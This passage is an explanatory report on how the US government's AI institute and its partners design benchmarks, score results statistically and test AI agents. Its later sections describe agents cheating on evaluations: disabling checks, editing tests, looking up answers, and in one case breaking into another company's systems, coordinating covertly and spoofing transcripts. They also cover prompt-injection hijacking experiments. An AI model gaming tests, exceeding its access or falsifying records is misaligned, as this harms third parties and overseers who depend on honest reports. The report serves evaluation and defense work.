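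Suppose the institute wants to know how well an unreleased model would repair the hospital's 200 broken programs, which contain real patient records. The hospital can't send the records to the developer, and the developer won't send its model to the hospital. The three parties could agree beforehand on the exact calculation and inspect the code that will carry it out. The model and the records would still have to be on the same system, perhaps a sealed computer that none of the parties can look into while it runs. The institute would receive only the agreed result, for example that the model repaired 174 of the 200 programs.

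Showing testers only the score protects both owners, but it keeps the testers from reading the model's work. They might miss that the model got some of its 174 repairs by switching off the checks that would have exposed a bad repair. They could ask for more detail, but each extra detail reveals a little more of what the owners wanted to protect.

The agreement covers research into such methods. NIST expects to use what it learns in voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI systems, including their effects on productivity. The agency did not announce that the institute already tests frontier models this way.

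### How access can fail

The window may be too short. An unsigned draft of the June order allowed the government 90 days, but the final order cut this to 30, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Developers have a reasonable case for the shorter period, because new models come out so often that three months is a large part of a model's time at the frontier. But the order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer three days and still meet its terms.

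Finding enough specialists is usually harder than finding enough computing time. At an hour each, the 30,000 clean runs needed to show that the hospital's agent almost never strays from its folder would fit into 30 days with 42 copies of the agent working at once. It is harder to add specialists, who have to learn how to get the best out of an unfamiliar model, read its work and judge whether a strange result is real. If they find a serious flaw on day 25 and the developer needs a week to repair it, the 30 days will end before anyone can test the repair. Thirty days may be enough to repeat an established set of tests, but it leaves little time to investigate a new kind of danger.

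A developer might also change the model after the test. The order doesn't require developers to release the version that the government examined. Even a well-meant fix can alter behaviour that the testers checked. After the launch, a developer can also replace the model or loosen its filters without changing the product's name. Testing the release candidate makes such changes less likely but doesn't rule them out. The testers would need to record exactly which version they examined, and someone would have to compare it with the version on sale.

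Developers can decline to take part, and the order sets no penalty for doing so, but they may not feel free to. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique from the Center for American Progress, argues that the government's interventions that summer made the program voluntary "in name only". Other developers may have no agreement with the institute. Its announcements of August 2024 and May 2026 name five companies, but not Meta. In the week of the White House meeting, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test, so its models have abilities worth examining.

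Access tied to release also misses earlier internal use. A developer can use a model internally for months before the 30 days begin, and an unreleased model can do damage. According to Nolan, an unreleased model was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The reported limits on employees would apply only during the review, which is probably the end of the internal-use period.

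Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are outside the framework, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). One argument for the exemption is that these models were still less capable than the best closed ones. It also spares companies that are trying to catch up. But some developers of open models are unhappy with it, because customers might prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left these developers out of the preview, and that some don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. Officials told the industry in August that they might add open-weight models later, as Mitchell reported.

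The exemption is hard to defend on grounds of risk. If testers find a flaw in a closed model after its launch, the developer can fix or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for open models than for equally capable closed ones. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and an American framework would have little power over their developers, who are unlikely to give the US government early access. The institute therefore tests such models after release, as it did with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. It needs no agreement with the developer to do this, because anyone can download the models.

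## Designing, running and scoring a benchmark evaluation

The institute's main guidance on turning a model's answers into a reliable score is NIST AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, which use software to score the answers. The draft divides an evaluation into three stages: define the objective and choose benchmarks, implement and run the evaluation, then analyse and report the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at companies that build or use AI and at third-party evaluators, which are independent of both the developer and the government. Comments closed on 31 March. NIST's list of institute news from late 2026 shows no final version, and even a final version would not stop developers from releasing a model that scores badly.

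The institute's foreign partners have built on the draft. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced that the international network of government institutes had completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. The guidance, International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, takes third-party evaluators through much the same steps as the draft but stops before the interpretation of results. The two documents agree closely, but this supports the practices less than agreement between independently developed documents would. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the institute hosted the members' December 2025 meeting on the subject, and the resulting consensus reflected much of the institute's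 own work.

### Deciding what to measure

The evaluator starts with the purpose of the test. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) reported that the draft tells evaluators to write down what they are trying to measure and how they will use the results. If the hospital wants to choose among three coding agents, it needs a test on which their scores differ. If it wants to let one agent work alone at night, it should care more about the worst repairs than the average. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft as saying that high-stakes risk assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior".

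Next, the evaluator defines the construct, which is the ability or property that the test is supposed to measure. "Skill at repairing programs" is too vague to check a test against. "Repairing, within an hour, faults that a supplier's update has caused in programs that transfer laboratory results" is specific enough that someone could go through the 200 programs and remove those that don't fit. This definition also makes clear what the test leaves out, such as whether the agent can explain its repair to a technician.

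A test has construct validity if it measures what the evaluator claims it measures, but many tests do not. A multiple-choice quiz about programming is easy to run, but a model could do well on it and still be bad at finding a fault in an unfamiliar program. The hospital could use the quiz as a proxy if it had evidence that quiz scores predict how well a model repairs software. The network advises evaluators to record whether a benchmark measures the construct directly, is only related to it, or predicts some outcome they care about. Evaluators often have to use a proxy for dangerous capabilities, because they cannot test a model by having it help with a real attack.

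Automation makes this error more likely. Smith reported that, according to the draft, automated benchmarks work best for structured tasks that stay stable over time and have verifiable answers, and less well for tasks that are subjective or involve people. The network warns that automating pushes evaluators towards whatever software can score. An automated test at the hospital might count laboratory results that reach the right patient but leave out repairs that the night shift can follow, because those are harder to count.

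The questions must also be suitably difficult. If all three agents repair 198 of the 200 programs, the benchmark is saturated and can't help the hospital choose. A human baseline makes a score easier to interpret. A score of 10% may be impressive if the hospital's own technicians score 5%. The programs should also come from a variety of sources. If 150 of them came from one supplier, an agent could score well by being good at repairing that supplier's programs.

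The harshest criticism of the draft concerned this first stage and came from the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organizations, in NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The alliance had used the draft to test whether language models show racial bias when they recommend houses to buyers. It concluded that evaluators make their highest-stakes decisions when they choose what to measure, and that the draft gave them no explicit guidance on civil rights. It wanted evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and healthcare to test for discrimination and report results separately for each protected group.

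That seems right as a matter of measurement, regardless of the politics. An average can hide a group for which the system works badly. If the hospital's agent repaired most programs but regularly failed on those that handle names with accents, a single score for all 200 would not reveal the pattern. The institute may be reluctant to take up the request because its mandate no longer mentions individual rights, but nothing in the draft stops an evaluator from fulfilling it.

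### Leaked questions and NIST's sequestered tests

A benchmark can measure the right construct and still give a false score because the model has seen the questions, a problem called contamination. Developers train models on vast amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks and their answers are freely available. Suppose an agent can repair 69 percent of programs like the hospital's, but 40 of the 200, a typical mix of easy and hard ones, were in its training data along with their repairs. If it remembers all 40, it will repair those and about 110 of the other 160, for a score of 75 percent. The network adds that training on a benchmark's format alone can raise a score.

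Evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping the questions or answers private. In July 2026 NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a program that does this for other organizations. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, not the institute, runs it. The *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes how data providers submit an original dataset that nobody else can see, with a task to perform on it, and model providers submit models. NIST tests the models in the order they arrive and publishes a leaderboard showing each score and its uncertainty. Data providers learn how leading models perform on their material without having to build a test system, and developers can compare their models with rivals' on questions that none of them could train on.

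AITE is still small. It began with results from a single model on three image-analysis tasks, which involve quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos. None of these tasks concerns a dangerous capability. NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks but has set no dates for the later phases. NIST warns readers in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* not to expect similar performance on new data or tasks, and says that a result is not an endorsement.

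Even when the questions are secret, a developer can fit its model to the test by submitting one version after another and learning from the scores which changes help. This is an example of Goodhart's Law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. Marks (2026) reported in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* that NIST discusses the law in its August 2026 TEVV-Athlon draft and recommends several complementary methods, including tests in real use.

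An organization builds its own TEVV-Athlon in four stages, which Marks lists as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". In NIST's sporting terms, a set of Events and Tools produces data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organization wants to measure. For the hospital, one Event might be the repair test and another a week-long trial with the technicians. Both could supply data on whether the repairs are safe to approve.

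Marks, a consultant on technology risk, likes the framework because it has no fixed list of tests that every system must pass, so it is harder to reduce to ticking boxes. Two hospitals that each built their own TEVV-Athlon would probably learn more about their own needs than they would from a public benchmark, but they would have trouble comparing their results.

### Running the test fairly

In late 2024, Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* found that most benchmarks were strongest in design and weakest in implementation. Many implementation decisions look like technical details but can change a score by more than the difference between two models' scores.

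The evaluator has to decide how much time or money each agent can use. Many models can do more or less reasoning before they answer, and more reasoning generally improves the result and costs more. If one agent gets an hour per program and another gets ten minutes, the hospital can't tell whether the winner is better or just had more time. The evaluator could give each agent equal time, but equal money may suit a buyer better, because a cheap agent could then make several attempts for the price of one by an expensive agent. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should instead give each model the settings that suit it best. This is called elicitation, and it matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities. Any of these choices can be fair if it fits the evaluation's purpose and the report states it.

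The network says evaluators should always grade models' outputs in the same way but can vary how they produce those outputs. If the instructions confuse a model, its results reveal little about what it could do with clearer instructions.

If the hospital keeps rewriting the instructions until the score on its 200 programs goes up, some of the gain will come from quirks of those 200. To avoid this, the network recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. The hospital could use four programs to experiment with, 146 for tuning the instructions, and 50 that nobody looks at until the final run. This split follows the network's rule of thumb of putting 70 to 80 percent of the questions in the tuning set. However, a final score based on only 50 programs is much less precise than one based on all 200. The network notes that the absolute size of the sets is usually what matters, so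 an evaluator with thousands of questions can tune on a much smaller share.

A model may differ depending on which company runs it. Companies that run models for customers sometimes store the parameters at lower precision to save money, or limit how much text the model can take in. Testers should therefore record which company ran the model and compare a few early results with the developer's published scores. A large discrepancy may mean they are testing a degraded version.

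The network recommends small trial runs before the full one and complete logs of what the model received and produced. People should read some of these logs, especially those of failures, because a model that misread the instructions or refused the task gets the same zero as one that lacked the ability. A model can also score without having the ability, for example by looking up the answer. Smith reported that the draft treats internet access as an especially important choice for this reason.

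### Checking the grader

For the repair test, a short program can check exactly whether the right result reached the right patient. Open-ended answers are harder to score, so evaluators often have another language model judge them against a rubric, a written set of criteria for each mark. The judge makes mistakes. Suppose it passes 10 percent of bad repairs and fails 2 percent of good ones. An agent that repairs 69 percent would then score 0.69 × 0.98 + 0.31 × 0.10 = 70.7 percent, and an agent that never repaired anything would score 10 percent. Running more trials doesn't correct these scores, because the judge keeps making the same kinds of mistake.

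The network advises evaluators to compare the judge's marks with human ones on a representative sample. It mentions one technique, prediction-powered inference, that uses the sample to correct the score. Suppose the judge passes 71 percent of the repairs. Technicians recheck 100 of them at random and find that the judge passed five bad repairs and failed three good ones. That is a net two too many passes per hundred, so the corrected estimate is 69 percent. With a sample of only 100, however, the correction has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, far more than the two points it corrects. The technicians would have to recheck over 700 repairs to reduce that margin to two points.

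Both groups of critics had found such errors in practice. NFHA reported that its automated scoring had missed invented information and faulty prompts, which people found when they audited the raw data. It also warned that a company may withdraw its judge model, which would prevent anyone from repeating the evaluation. The Princeton University researchers found mistakes in the answer key of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. An agent that solved a task and expressed confidence could look overconfident because the answer key was wrong.

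### One set of answers, several scores

The last stage is analysis and reporting. Suppose the hospital gives an agent each of its 200 programs five times, 1,000 attempts in all. Some of the programs are much harder than others. The agent repairs 120 of them with a probability of 0.95 on each attempt, and the other 80 with a probability of 0.30. Its mean accuracy is

(120 × 0.95 + 80 × 0.30) ÷ 200 = 138 ÷ 200 = 69 percent.

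The hospital could also count a program as repaired if at least one of the five attempts works, a measure called pass@5. The agent is then almost certain to repair each easy program and has a 1 − 0.70⁵ = 0.83 probability of repairing each hard one, so its expected score rises to 93 percent. If most of the five attempts must work, the expected score is about 66 percent, and if all five must work, it is about 46 percent.

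All of these figures are correct, but they suit different uses. Pass@5 makes sense if a technician can quickly pick out the good repair, and the strictest count makes sense if nobody will check. But a supplier that advertises 93 percent beside a rival's mean of 75 percent misleads its customers. The network asks evaluators to state exactly how they combined the attempts.

Smith reported that the draft also calls for qualified claims. The hospital could safely write that this version of the agent, with an hour per attempt and no internet access, repaired 69 percent of these 200 programs on average, but "The agent can repair hospital software" would go well beyond the evidence. According to the Princeton comment, the draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions, and it treats the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. *What information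 should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's ISED, points out that how much evaluators disclose varies with their interests.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The draft also recommends a measure of uncertainty for each score. To calculate one, evaluators must first decide which quantity they are estimating. The hospital might want to know how well the agent repairs these 200 programs, or how well it would repair others like them, including the ones that will break next year. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy, meaning expected performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, and the second generalized accuracy, meaning expected performance on the wider population of questions like them.

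In the hospital's case, the best estimate of both is 69 percent, but their margins of error differ. Each margin is based on the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate from the true value. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the estimate gives a 95 percent confidence interval. If the hospital repeated the whole evaluation many times, about 95 percent of the intervals it calculated would contain the true value.

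For benchmark accuracy, the programs are fixed, so the only luck is in the agent's attempts. An attempt that succeeds with probability p has a variance of p × (1 − p):

- easy programs: 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475
- hard programs: 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21
- average over all 200: (120 × 0.0475 + 80 × 0.21) ÷ 200 = 0.1125
- standard error over 1,000 attempts: √(0.1125 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0106
- 95 percent margin: 1.96 × 0.0106 = 0.021, or 2.1 points

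For generalized accuracy, there is also luck in which programs ended up in the benchmark. Another collection of 200 might contain 110 easy ones, or 130. The calculation therefore has to include how much the programs differ from one another:

- variance between programs: 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.69)² + 0.4 × (0.30 − 0.69)² = 0.1014
- variance that remains within each program after five attempts: 0.1125 ÷ 5 = 0.0225
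- total for each program's average: 0.1014 + 0.0225 = 0.1239
- standard error over 200 programs: √(0.1239 ÷ 200) = 0.0249
- 95 percent margin: 1.96 × 0.0249 = 0.049, or 4.9 points

So the hospital can say that the agent's accuracy is between about 67 and 71 percent on these programs, but only that it is between 64 and 74 percent on programs of this kind. In practice, the hospital wouldn't know the agent's chance of success on each program and would have to estimate the variances from the results. To get the standard error for generalized accuracy, it calculates the agent's success rate on each program, takes the standard deviation of the 200 rates, and divides by √200. For benchmark accuracy it needs at least two attempts per program, because a single success looks the same whether the agent had a 95 percent or a 30 percent chance of succeeding.

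The table shows how the margins change with the number of programs and attempts, for the same mix of easy and hard programs.

| Programs | Attempts at each | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 4.6 points | 6.4 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 200 | 50 | 0.7 points | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 50 | 5 | 4.2 points | 9.8 points |

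Making ten times as many attempts at the same programs hardly improves the estimate of generalized accuracy, because the extra attempts provide no information about other programs. A thousand attempts improve the estimate far more if each is at a different program. The last row shows the result if the hospital keeps only 50 programs for the final run, which protects against overfitting but doubles its margin.

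A common mistake is to treat 1,000 attempts at 200 programs as if they were attempts at 1,000 different programs. This gives a margin of 2.9 points, which is too wide for benchmark accuracy and far too narrow for generalized accuracy.

The generalized margin also assumes that the questions resemble a random sample from the population of interest, but benchmark writers rarely choose them that way. The hospital collected whatever programs had broken, and next year a new supplier may cause different kinds of faults. The margin of 4.9 points includes only the random variation from sampling programs like the old ones, not errors from leaked questions, a bad grader or a change in the work.

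### How two models can differ on only one measure

Suppose a second agent has a 0.95 probability of repairing each of 108 programs and a 0.30 probability of repairing each of the other 92. Its mean accuracy is 65.1 percent, 3.9 points below the first agent's. To compare the two agents, the hospital needs the standard error of the difference.

For benchmark accuracy, it adds the two variances. The second agent's average variance per attempt is 0.1223, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.1125 ÷ 1,000 + 0.1223 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0153, and the margin is 3.0 points. The difference of 3.9 points is larger than the margin, so chance in the attempts is an unlikely explanation for the first agent's better performance on these 200 programs.

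Generalized accuracy depends on whether the agents find the same programs hard. Say they don't: 42 programs are easy for the first agent and hard for the second, while 30 are the other way round. The rest are equally hard for both. The first agent leads by 65 points on each of the 42 and trails by 65 on each of the 30. These gaps have a variance of 0.1506 across the 200 programs. Adding what remains of the luck in five attempts by each agent gives

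√((0.1506 + 0.0225 + 0.0245) ÷ 200) = 0.0314,

for a margin of 6.2 points. Now 3.9 points is well within the margin. The first agent's lead comes from having 42 programs of its favoured kind in the benchmark against 30 of the other, and a new collection could easily reverse that.

The result would change if the second agent struggled with every program the first one does, plus 12 more. The margin of error would then shrink to 3.7 points, and the lead would just exceed it. Evaluators should compare two models question by question where they can, because checking whether their confidence intervals overlap ignores that both models faced the same questions.

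A buyer who will use the agents on new programs should care about the generalized result, and would have little reason to pay more for the first agent. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a leaderboard that only ranks models on a fixed set of questions.

### What a mixed model adds

So far the calculations have used only averages and variances. NIST AI 800-3 also demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that is common in other fields but that few AI evaluators use. In a simple version for benchmarks, the chance p that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

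ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The expression on the left is the log-odds of success. It is 0 when the chance of success is 50 percent, about 2.94 at 95 percent and about −0.85 at 30 percent. Using log-odds keeps the predicted chance between 0 and 100 percent, no matter how able the model is or how hard the question is. Each model's ability is a fixed number. Question difficulty is a random effect, meaning the method treats the questions as draws from a population, usually one in which difficulty follows a bell curve.

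*Mixed* refers to this combination of fixed and random effects, both of which evaluators can choose to suit the test. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used such a method to compare language models on questions about research papers. It included fixed effects for the models and questions, and a random effect for each paper because some papers are harder than others. The analysis found no strong evidence that four models differed from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but this does not show that they were equally good. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), which compared versions of Google's Gemini, let difficulty vary among 428 questions and among the nine subtests that contained them, which helps when questions in the same subtest are similar.

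To get generalized accuracy, the evaluator has to convert the log-odds to probabilities and average those over all the difficulties in the population. Using only a question of average difficulty can give a different result. In the hospital's case, the average log-odds are 0.6 × 2.94 − 0.4 × 0.85 = 1.43, which corresponds to a probability of 81 percent, but the agent's mean accuracy is 69 percent.

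The main benefit is greater precision. If difficulty follows a bell curve, the evaluator has to estimate only the curve's centre and width, so the same answers give a narrower margin of error. But the bell-curve assumption must be roughly true, and the hospital's example violates it. The programs there form two clumps, at 2.94 and −0.85, with none near the average, where a bell curve would put most of them. The simple version above also gives each question a single difficulty for all models, which would misdescribe the two agents with different strengths. An evaluator could plot the estimated difficulties, notice the clumps and choose a better statistical model. NIST counts such checks as an advantage because they can reveal problems with the benchmark itself.

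Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on the results of 22 frontier models on three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond, where they gave similar estimates of accuracy but different margins of error. The usual calculation, the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, gave margins that were much too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Repeated trials made them narrower, and the mixed model made them narrower still. NIST also noted that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

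The better reason to use a mixed model may be that it separates how much results vary between questions from how much they vary between attempts at the same question. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the models averaged about 83 percent both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. But results on the table problems varied less between attempts and more between questions. A second attempt is therefore more likely to change the outcome on a logic question than on a table question. For the table problems, developers would do better to find out which questions the models get wrong and why.

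On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST offers two possible explanations: different questions are hard for people and for models, or the ratings were inaccurate even for people. Either would weaken a claim that a model has reached "expert level" because it answers questions the writers labelled as expert.

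## Testing AI agents

A model that answers questions produces text, which testers can score afterwards. The hospital's coding agent might instead read twenty files, try three repairs, run each of them and send a trial laboratory result before it stops. Testers have to judge the whole series of actions, some of which can do damage during the test.

An agent normally consists of a model and scaffolding, the software that gives the model its tools, according to NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). A score therefore applies to one model with a specific budget, environment and set of tools. In 2025 the institute was running SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults from open-source software, with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation was unclear about which was right.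 The institute noticed the difference by reading transcripts that the other evaluators had posted, according to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

An agent has more chances to make a mistake on a long task. If a repair takes 50 steps, each with a 99 percent chance of going right, and one mistake ruins it, the agent will complete only about 60 percent of its repairs. Real agents may do better than this because they can notice a mistake and go back. They may also misread the fault at the start, in which case the repair fails even if they do the next 49 steps well.

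### Setting up and running the test

The testers first build an environment for the agent to work in. The hospital would need a copy of its records system with invented patients, the broken program, and a supply of laboratory results to transfer. It would also have to search the copy for anything left in it that reveals the answer, such as a later version of the program. The institute once overlooked a configuration file that contained the solution to a hacking puzzle, and agents found it.

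Next, the testers isolate the environment. The trial system shouldn't hold any password that works on the real system, and messages should go to a dummy mailbox. If the agent needs the internet, the testers can allow a short list of addresses and route the traffic through a gateway they monitor.

Testers then set the agent's tools, its rules, and its budget of time, money and actions. Rules can be too strict as well as too loose. In one test, agents have to attack a server through a specified vulnerability. The institute used to forbid them to look up anything more about the vulnerability, but now lets them download the server software's source code, because human researchers would do the same. They still may not look up somebody else's analysis. Testers should also decide how much supervision the agent gets. GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* described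 a recommendation to test agents at several levels of autonomy. For the hospital, that could mean one set of runs in which a technician approves each change and another in which the agent works alone.

The testers run each task several times and restore the environment after every run, because otherwise the second run might start with the first one's repair already in place. They then read the transcripts of the instructions, the model's comments and its actions. Testers can't tell from a pass rate whether a better-adapted agent would solve more tasks, as UK AISI noted in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. A transcript might show, for example, that the agent kept failing because a tool returned its output in a confusing format.

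The institute has too many transcripts for its staff to read, so it uses language models as reviewers. Each reviewer gets a list of forbidden behaviours with examples, the intended solution, and whether the run passed. The institute started with reviewers that flagged too much, since people can dismiss false alarms but won't see cases the reviewers miss. It combines the marks of several reviewers and has used their disagreements to find unclear rules. NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint guide to building such tools, which the institute later contributed to with UK AISI and other evaluators.

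The testers score both the outcome and the agent's method. If the agent delivers the right result by switching off a safety check, the hospital should record a pass for the outcome and a failure for the method. A single score of zero would lose information, because the agent might have been able to make the repair properly.

### Whether an agent succeeds every time

If an agent has a 90 percent chance of completing a task on each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding on all ten of ten runs is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of succeeding on all ten, it would need about a 99 percent chance on each run.

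A second agent could also average 90 percent, but by always succeeding at nine tasks in ten and always failing at the tenth. The hospital could find out which programs this agent can't repair, give those to a technician, and trust the agent with the rest. The hospital couldn't do this with the first agent, which could fail on any program.

Researchers at Princeton University made this distinction central to the comment they sent NIST in March 2026. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task, and calculated twelve measures of reliability. The measures fall into four groups:

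- consistency, or whether the agent does the same thing when the conditions are the same
- robustness, or how well it copes when the conditions change
- predictability, or whether it can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety, or how often it breaks set limits and how much harm that does

Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but an overall score for the first three groups improved only marginally. Agents often handled server failures well but failed when someone reworded the same request. Most couldn't predict which tasks they would get wrong. If that holds for the hospital's agent, telling it to call a technician whenever it is unsure won't protect patients much.

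The researchers describe their findings as preliminary and based on few benchmarks, and developers have since released several more generations of models. The figures may be out of date, but the case for measuring reliability separately doesn't depend on them. The institute's draft on benchmarks discusses repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want the draft to require repeated runs, and to have evaluators report how severe failures are as well as how often they happen. They point out that an agent with 90 percent accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

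### How easily attackers can hijack an agent

The institute's hijacking experiments of January 2025 tested agents against an attacker, whereas reliability tests assume that nobody is trying to make the agent fail. According to NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the institute used AgentDojo, a public testing framework from ETH Zurich with simulated tools for office work, travel, workplace chat and banking. In each scenario, the agent has an ordinary task and comes across an attacker's hidden instructions while doing it. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

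The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack worked 11 percent of the time. The institute's staff and testers from UK AISI then developed attacks specifically for this model, using some of the office tasks. When they tested these attacks on office tasks they had held back, the best one worked 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about where an agent works.

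An evaluator who had used only the published attacks would have reported that the agent was fairly secure. The model did resist those attacks, but that was little evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

The study also looked at five malicious tasks separately. The average success rate was 57 percent across tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files. The file theft rarely worked, but the agent was often tricked into running a malicious program, which could give the attacker a way into the user's computer. That result would matter more to the hospital than the average.

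When the institute tried each attack 25 times instead of once, the average rate of at least one success rose from 57 to 80 percent. If every attack had a 57 percent chance of working on each attempt, each would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. The 80 percent rate therefore suggests that some attacks almost never worked in some scenarios, even with repeated attempts.

About a year later the institute helped to analyse a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models, according to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. They succeeded at least once against every model, but with an average of more than 19,000 attempts per model, this shows only that none was immune. The more useful findings for a buyer are that the models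 differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and that the more capable ones weren't always more secure.

Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, but attacks that worked on less resistant models seldom worked on the most resistant. An evaluator with little time could therefore start with attacks that have already worked on a resistant model. They would still need new attacks, since the next model may have weaknesses of its own.

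Developers can also limit what a hijacked agent can do. The institute's January 2026 request for information on agent security (Federal Register, 2026) mentioned giving agents only the access they need. If the hospital's agent can't send anything outside the building, a hijacker can't use it to email records to a stranger.

### Agents that get the score without doing the task

Some agents undermine a test even when no one attacks them. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, institute researchers Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it. By this definition, an agent can cheat without intending to deceive anyone. They used AI reviewers to search old transcripts, and people confirmed each successful case. The table gives their results.

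| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of logs in which cheating worked, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (puzzles from hacking competitions) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later code in which someone had already fixed the fault | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check in the code to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, the institute's own version | Overloaded a server instead of using the specified vulnerability | 4.8% |

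Most of these rates are low, but they are averages over several models. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* shows that OpenAI's o4-mini produced every case found of code that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests without fixing the bug. It did this on five of 498 tasks, which raised its score by one percentage point. That could change the ranking of two closely matched models.

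Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer without solving the puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none guessed right. Agents also edited the tests used to score their work, which didn't help because the scoring system restores the original tests first. These attempts didn't affect the scores, so a tester who looked only at the scores would have missed this evidence of the agents' tendencies.

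The institute now runs its coding tests offline. In hacking tests, it lets agents install software and visit a few approved sites. It also recommends adding checks that the agent doesn't know about and failing any run that breaks the rules. But a real attacker would have full internet access, and the institute acknowledges that for some tasks, allowing it may be the most realistic way to measure the most a model can do.

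### When the test itself causes harm

The transcripts in that study were from 2025 or earlier, and the agents had mostly cheated inside the test environment. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model that it had made less likely to refuse. The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether agents can find and use real software vulnerabilities. OpenAI said, as quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, that the models were extremely focused on solving the benchmark and concluded that Hugging Face might have solutions to it.

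Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that the agents had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent several days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board, and that 700 took part in the attack.

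The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI had first said they were looking for solutions. If the investigators are right, hiding the solutions better might not have prevented the attack. The investigators had more evidence than OpenAI did when it made its early statement, but they spent only six days on site and concentrated on one week of activity.

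They also found that 7 percent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. This is a serious problem for the procedure described above, which relies on transcripts to catch cheating. Testers should compare each transcript with a second record of the agent's actions, made by a system the agent can't reach.

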